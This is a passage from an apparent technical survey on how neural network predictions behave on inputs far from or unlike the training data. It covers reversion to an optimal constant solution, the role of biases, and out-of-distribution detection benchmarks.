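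For regression, the corresponding aim is an error estimate that grows with distance from the training data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) studies how to bound the difference between the network and any function that fits the data within a tolerance and satisfies given assumptions. For example, if the true function's slope never exceeds L and the network's never exceeds M, the error can grow by at most L + M per unit of distance from a training point. This bound holds only if L is correct, which the data alone cannot establish.

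*Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) tests a stricter property for networks built from splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. It measures the share of sampled directions in which uncertainty increases as the input moves away from the nearest training point or knot. A model can have the correct limit at infinity and still score poorly if its uncertainty dips along the way.

Low confidence far away also has a drawback, because it cannot distinguish an unusual member of a known class from a member of a new one. *CCD* (2026) analyses this problem for models that classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled example rows. In the paper's model of such predictions, if all classes are equally likely beforehand, confidence tends toward 1/K as a row moves away from the examples, whether its class is known or new. A patient who is unlike all the recorded patients but has a familiar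 disease then gets nearly the same low confidence as one with an unknown disease.

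## What happens on real high-dimensional inputs

As images and texts become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move toward a constant instead of growing. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found this pattern in image and text models trained with three different losses (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). The pattern is compatible with linear growth, because an image can become unfamiliar without moving far along any ray. Most unfamiliar images in standard tests are like this, and the theorems about infinite distance explain little about the errors on them.

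### The best guess without seeing the input

The optimal constant solution is the single prediction c with the lowest average loss over the N training labels yᵢ:

c* = the c that minimizes (1/N)·Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

For cross-entropy, c* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. For squared loss, c* is the mean label. Kang and colleagues also trained networks that output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. For these networks, c* is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of all the training labels, so it is much wider than the Gaussian typically predicted for one input.

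They hypothesize that predictions approach c* as inputs become less probable under the training distribution. A classifier's confidence would then fall toward 1/K, whereas it tends to 1 along a ray.

### Eight datasets

| Training data | Network | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-20 | Synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-50 | Sketches and artistic renditions |
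| Product photographs of furniture | ResNet-50 | Other photographs, clip art, art |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-18 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-34 | Patients from other countries |
| Faces, labelled with age | VGG-style network | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | DistilBERT, a small transformer | Other reviewers |

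To measure the shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from shifted inputs. For images, they used a linear classifier on features from a separate, pretrained network. The shift score is the average probability the classifier assigns to the correct source, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They measured how far the model's predictions were from the constant solution using either the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, or mean squared error. Over five training runs per model, predictions moved closer to the constant solution as the shift score rose, for all three losses and for both image and text models.

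The score shows whether two sets differ, but not how far apart they are. A linear classifier might separate ordinary photographs almost perfectly from sketches, and also from photographs multiplied by a million, so both comparisons would score close to 1. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is also weaker than the rest. To amplify the shift, the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones even on familiar data, so this selection alone could bring the average closer to the constant.

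When the researchers rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the Gaussian networks predicted a larger variance. This contradicts the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink toward zero, which would also make a softmax more uniform.

### How the biases take over

One layer computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is its input vector. Kang and colleagues explain the drift in four steps.

1. After training, W responds strongly to a few directions, and the vectors φ of training inputs lie mostly along them.
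2. The φ of an unfamiliar input lies less along these directions, so Wφ is shorter.
3. The same happens in later layers, so the loss accumulates.
4. The biases do not depend on the input. As Wφ shrinks, the layer's output approaches σ(b), and the remaining layers turn this into a fixed prediction.

They checked these steps on a four-layer digit network and a ResNet-20. In the later layers, the squared length of Wφ and the share of φ along the strongest directions of W both fell as the rotation or noise increased. Setting the input to a late layer to zero gave a prediction close to the optimal constant solution.

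A ResNet-50 tested on sketches and artistic renditions behaved similarly. So did smaller networks, whether they used batch normalization, layer normalization or neither. Layer normalization fixes the length of φ but not its direction, so Wφ can still shrink.

### A theory for networks without biases

Kang and colleagues support the mechanism with a theory of bias-free ReLU networks with two classes, y = ±1, and inputs of length at most 1. Training minimizes the exponential loss Σ exp(−y·f(x)) by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, which tends toward small weights that still give every training example a sufficient margin y·f(x). If the network is deeper and wider than the task requires, the best such solution has nearly rank-one weight matrices, which pass on roughly one direction and suppress the rest.

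The features of training inputs have to stay large, because otherwise the output could not reach the margin. For unfamiliar inputs, suppose that the part of their features along the surviving direction has an average length of at most ε in some layer. The theorem then bounds the average size of the output, up to a constant factor, by

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L)·√((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers, C₀ limits how much the whole network can stretch an input, and C₂ is another constant.

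This bound is too loose to prove that outputs shrink. As L grows, the second term tends to 1, but every input of length at most 1 already has an output of at most C₀. An earlier line of the proof contains the sharper term √(C^(2/L)·(L + 1)/L − 1), where C is a constant. This term tends to 0 with depth, so the argument can probably be repaired. It would still depend on Kang and colleagues' hypothesis that unfamiliar features miss the surviving direction.

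A second result covers networks with an output bias, which is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin. For exponential loss, the optimal constant output is ½·log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of positive labels. If the two classes are equally common among all examples and among those with the smallest margin, the bias and the optimal constant are both 0. If 90 percent of the labels are positive, the optimal constant is 1.10, but the proportionality determines at most the sign of the bias, not its size.

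The limit on input length also matters. The networks in this theory have no biases, so without the limit their outputs would grow in exact proportion to distance from the origin.

### Inputs that move away from the constant

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. The first was a set of adversarial digits, made by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. These digits had larger features than ordinary digits in every layer, and their predictions were farther from the constant, perhaps because the changes that raise the loss line up with the weights.

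The second exception was the network that predicts age from a face. Blurring the faces made the network's features smaller and brought its predictions closer to the constant. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, made the features larger and the predicted ages higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strongly activate a feature the network uses, and neither the shift score nor the amount of corruption predicts when this will happen.

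### Deciding when to abstain

If predictions drift toward a known constant, a designer can choose the loss so that the constant leads to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared loss to predict the reward of every option and then took the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the constant solution for each class is

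0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5,

and for abstaining it is 0. A network that falls back on the constant therefore abstains.

On four image datasets, the reward network abstained more often as the shift increased, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward network earned more on shifted images, by a margin that grew with the shift. Its rewards were also fairly close to those of a classifier whose confidence the researchers had calibrated on the shifted images themselves.

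However, the ordinary classifier had no rule for abstaining. At confidence p, a guess has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.8. The ordinary classifier could also be made to abstain whenever its confidence fell below 0.8, without a new loss. Kang and colleagues present their method as a demonstration and say that it is probably not the best available.

### Turning an input and scaling it

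Xu and colleagues follow one direction outward, while Kang and colleagues mostly change the direction of an input and keep its size within ordinary limits. A network with two inputs can show both effects. Suppose that three quarters of the training examples are positive and lie near (1, 0), and the rest are negative and lie near (−1, 0). The constant solution is a probability of 0.75, or a logit of about 1.1. Consider the network

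f(x, y) = 5·max(0, u) − 7·max(0, −u) + 1.1, with u = x + 0.1y.

| Input | Length of input | Length of hidden features | Logit | Probability of positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.998 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −5.9 | 0.003 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.998 |
| (0, 100) | 100 | 10 | 51.1 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻²³ |

Rotating the input from (1, 0) to (0, 1) keeps its length the same but makes the features ten times smaller, so the bias dominates and the probability comes close to 0.75. Scaling (0, 1) by ten returns the features to their earlier size and restores the confidence. The slope in this direction is 0.5, a tenth of the slope along (1, 0), but because it is not zero, confidence still tends to 1 as the input is scaled up further. If both coordinates must stay between −1 and 1, the probability on the vertical axis lies between 0.60 and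 0.83.

Valid images can't be scaled up indefinitely, because their pixel values are bounded. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so its length can't exceed 55.4, the length of an all-white image. That is only 1.7 times the length of a uniform noise image, which is about 32. Hein and colleagues had to multiply noise by a median factor of 8.1 to make their CIFAR-10 classifier 99.9 percent confident. Some corruptions, such as rotating a digit, hardly change an image's length.

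Rocha and colleagues also argue that growth and reversion are each correct in their own settings. They give three reasons why outputs may not diverge: softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalization bounds the activations, and in high dimensions the outputs for distant inputs depend on little more than the biases. The first reason does not rule out overconfidence, since a bounded probability can still tend to 1. The third holds for inputs in unfamiliar directions but not for inputs that are simply far away, because features eventually grow along most rays.

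Rocha and colleagues add that reversion can be more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurdly large value. The concern is fair for a regression network that outputs a single number. A classifier, or a network that also predicts its variance, can at least signal the problem.

### Nearly perpendicular inputs

High input dimension can also lead a network's output toward the constant. Ziomek and colleagues remark that the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant when the inputs have very many dimensions and are not too large. They connect this to Kang and colleagues' findings, and a short calculation shows how the two are related.

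Take n training inputs of length R, all perpendicular to one another. With the bias-free two-layer kernel, K is 2πR² between an input and itself and R² between two different inputs. Let a new input be perpendicular to all of them and have length cR, so its kernel value with each is cR². The kernel regression formula then gives

f(x) = c · (mean label) · n/(n + 2π − 1).

With 1,000 examples, the last factor is 0.995. At ordinary length (c = 1), the network therefore outputs almost exactly the mean label, which is the optimal constant solution for squared loss. At ten times that length, it outputs about ten times the mean label. The network's output thus reverts to the constant when the input's direction changes, but grows linearly when the input is scaled.

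Ziomek and colleagues also note that their proof of unbounded outputs requires training inputs with positive inner products, while random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Unprocessed images generally do have positive inner products, because their pixel values are never negative. Even for two images of uniform noise, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.75. Subtracting the mean brings images closer to perpendicular, though real images still share a lot of structure.

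### Do unfamiliar images have smaller features?

Later studies disagree about how general the shrinking is. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that house numbers lie closer to the origin of a CIFAR-10 network's feature space than CIFAR-10 images do, even after ordinary cross-entropy training. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) similarly derives that the average features of an out-of-distribution class tend to zero late in training with weight decay. Under the paper's assumptions, though, a class is out-of-distribution exactly when the network's average output for it is uniform, so the result does not predict which real images will behave this way.

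Language models show a related pattern. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) finds that less familiar inputs concentrate the last hidden state on fewer dimensions. But a sparser vector doesn't necessarily have a smaller norm.

The strongest contrary evidence is in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025). In a range of ImageNet classifiers, photographs of unfamiliar objects often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, while noise and single-colour images had short ones. Müller and Hein argue that earlier reports of short feature vectors for unfamiliar images relied mostly on simple, heavily trained networks.

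The two sets of measurements do not conflict directly. Müller and Hein measured the length of φ in the last hidden layer, whereas Kang and colleagues mainly measured Wφ, which is short if φ points in directions that W suppresses. Long features can therefore produce small differences between logits. Even so, the length of a network's features does not reliably indicate whether an input resembles the training data.

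Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also fail when feature vectors are short. A common detector measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average relative to the usual spread. Müller and Hein rescaled one network's feature vectors for unfamiliar images. The detector flagged every image when the vectors were twice their original length. At about half the original length or less, it accepted them all as familiar, even at length zero. This explains why some detectors miss plain black images, which should be easy to detect. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance improved detection in 41 of 44 models.

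### Near and far unfamiliar images

Detection researchers divide unfamiliar inputs into near and far. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the two groups by distance in feature space and calls far inputs very easy to detect. In image benchmarks, "far" inputs are usually photographs of very different subjects, so they are still a bounded distance from the training data.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested three ImageNet classifiers on near and far unfamiliar images. The near images showed objects similar to ImageNet's classes, and the far ones included textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table shows how often a classifier was more confident on an ImageNet test image than on an unfamiliar one, and how many unfamiliar images passed a confidence threshold that 95 percent of test images pass.

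| Network | Test image more confident: near | Test image more confident: far | Passed: near | Passed: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5% | 86.0% | 81.9% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Swin-T | 76.8% | 86.3% | 71.1% | 49.2% |

Confidence separates far images from familiar ones better than it separates near images from familiar ones. We would expect the opposite if the growth in the confidence theorem dominated at these distances. Reversion to the constant solution fits better, but it is far from complete, since about half of the far images still pass as familiar. On house numbers, the confidence of Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier also stayed far above the constant solution of 0.10.

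Shin and Kim's explanation resembles Kang and colleagues' mechanism. Far images largely fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class, while near images activate them much as familiar images do. The biases are therefore unlikely to dominate the network's output for a near image.

Shin and Kim try to catch more near images by measuring how unusual an input is along 16 directions typical of its predicted class, then adding this measure to an existing detector's score. Adding it improved the separation of near images in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. But when it was added to the confidence score, 63 to 69 percent of near images still passed in the three networks above. In Müller and Hein's larger comparison, an average of 65.6 percent of near images passed with plain confidence and 52.9 percent with their own method.

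*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some of these errors are unavoidable. Most detectors test whether the features are unusual or the prediction is uncertain, rather than whether the input comes from the training distribution. If a new kind of animal produces the same features as a known one, no score based on those features can separate them, regardless of how the network behaves far from the training data.

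Other researchers disagree that far inputs are easy to detect. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3.1 million objects, mostly foods such as grains and nuts, in an industrial sorting machine. They tested 22 detection methods and concluded that detection remains unsolved even for far inputs and for extreme inputs, which came from unrelated image collections. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also notes that extreme inputs can be difficult for some detectors. These findings fit the table above, where far images are easier to detect than near ones but still pass about half the time.

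Failures on extreme images are not evidence for the confidence theorem either. The theorem concerns classifiers whose logits grow too large, and a detector that accepts a black image because its features are too small fails for nearly the opposite reason.

Behavior far from the training data matters more where nothing keeps inputs within their usual range, as with dates, laboratory values and sensor error codes. It can also matter for images if there is a software mistake. Many classifiers are built for pixel values between 0 and 1, but image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A program that doesn't divide by 255 moves every image 255 times as far from the origin. That is about nine times the largest median factor by which Hein and colleagues had to scale noise to make an ordinary classifier almost certain about it.
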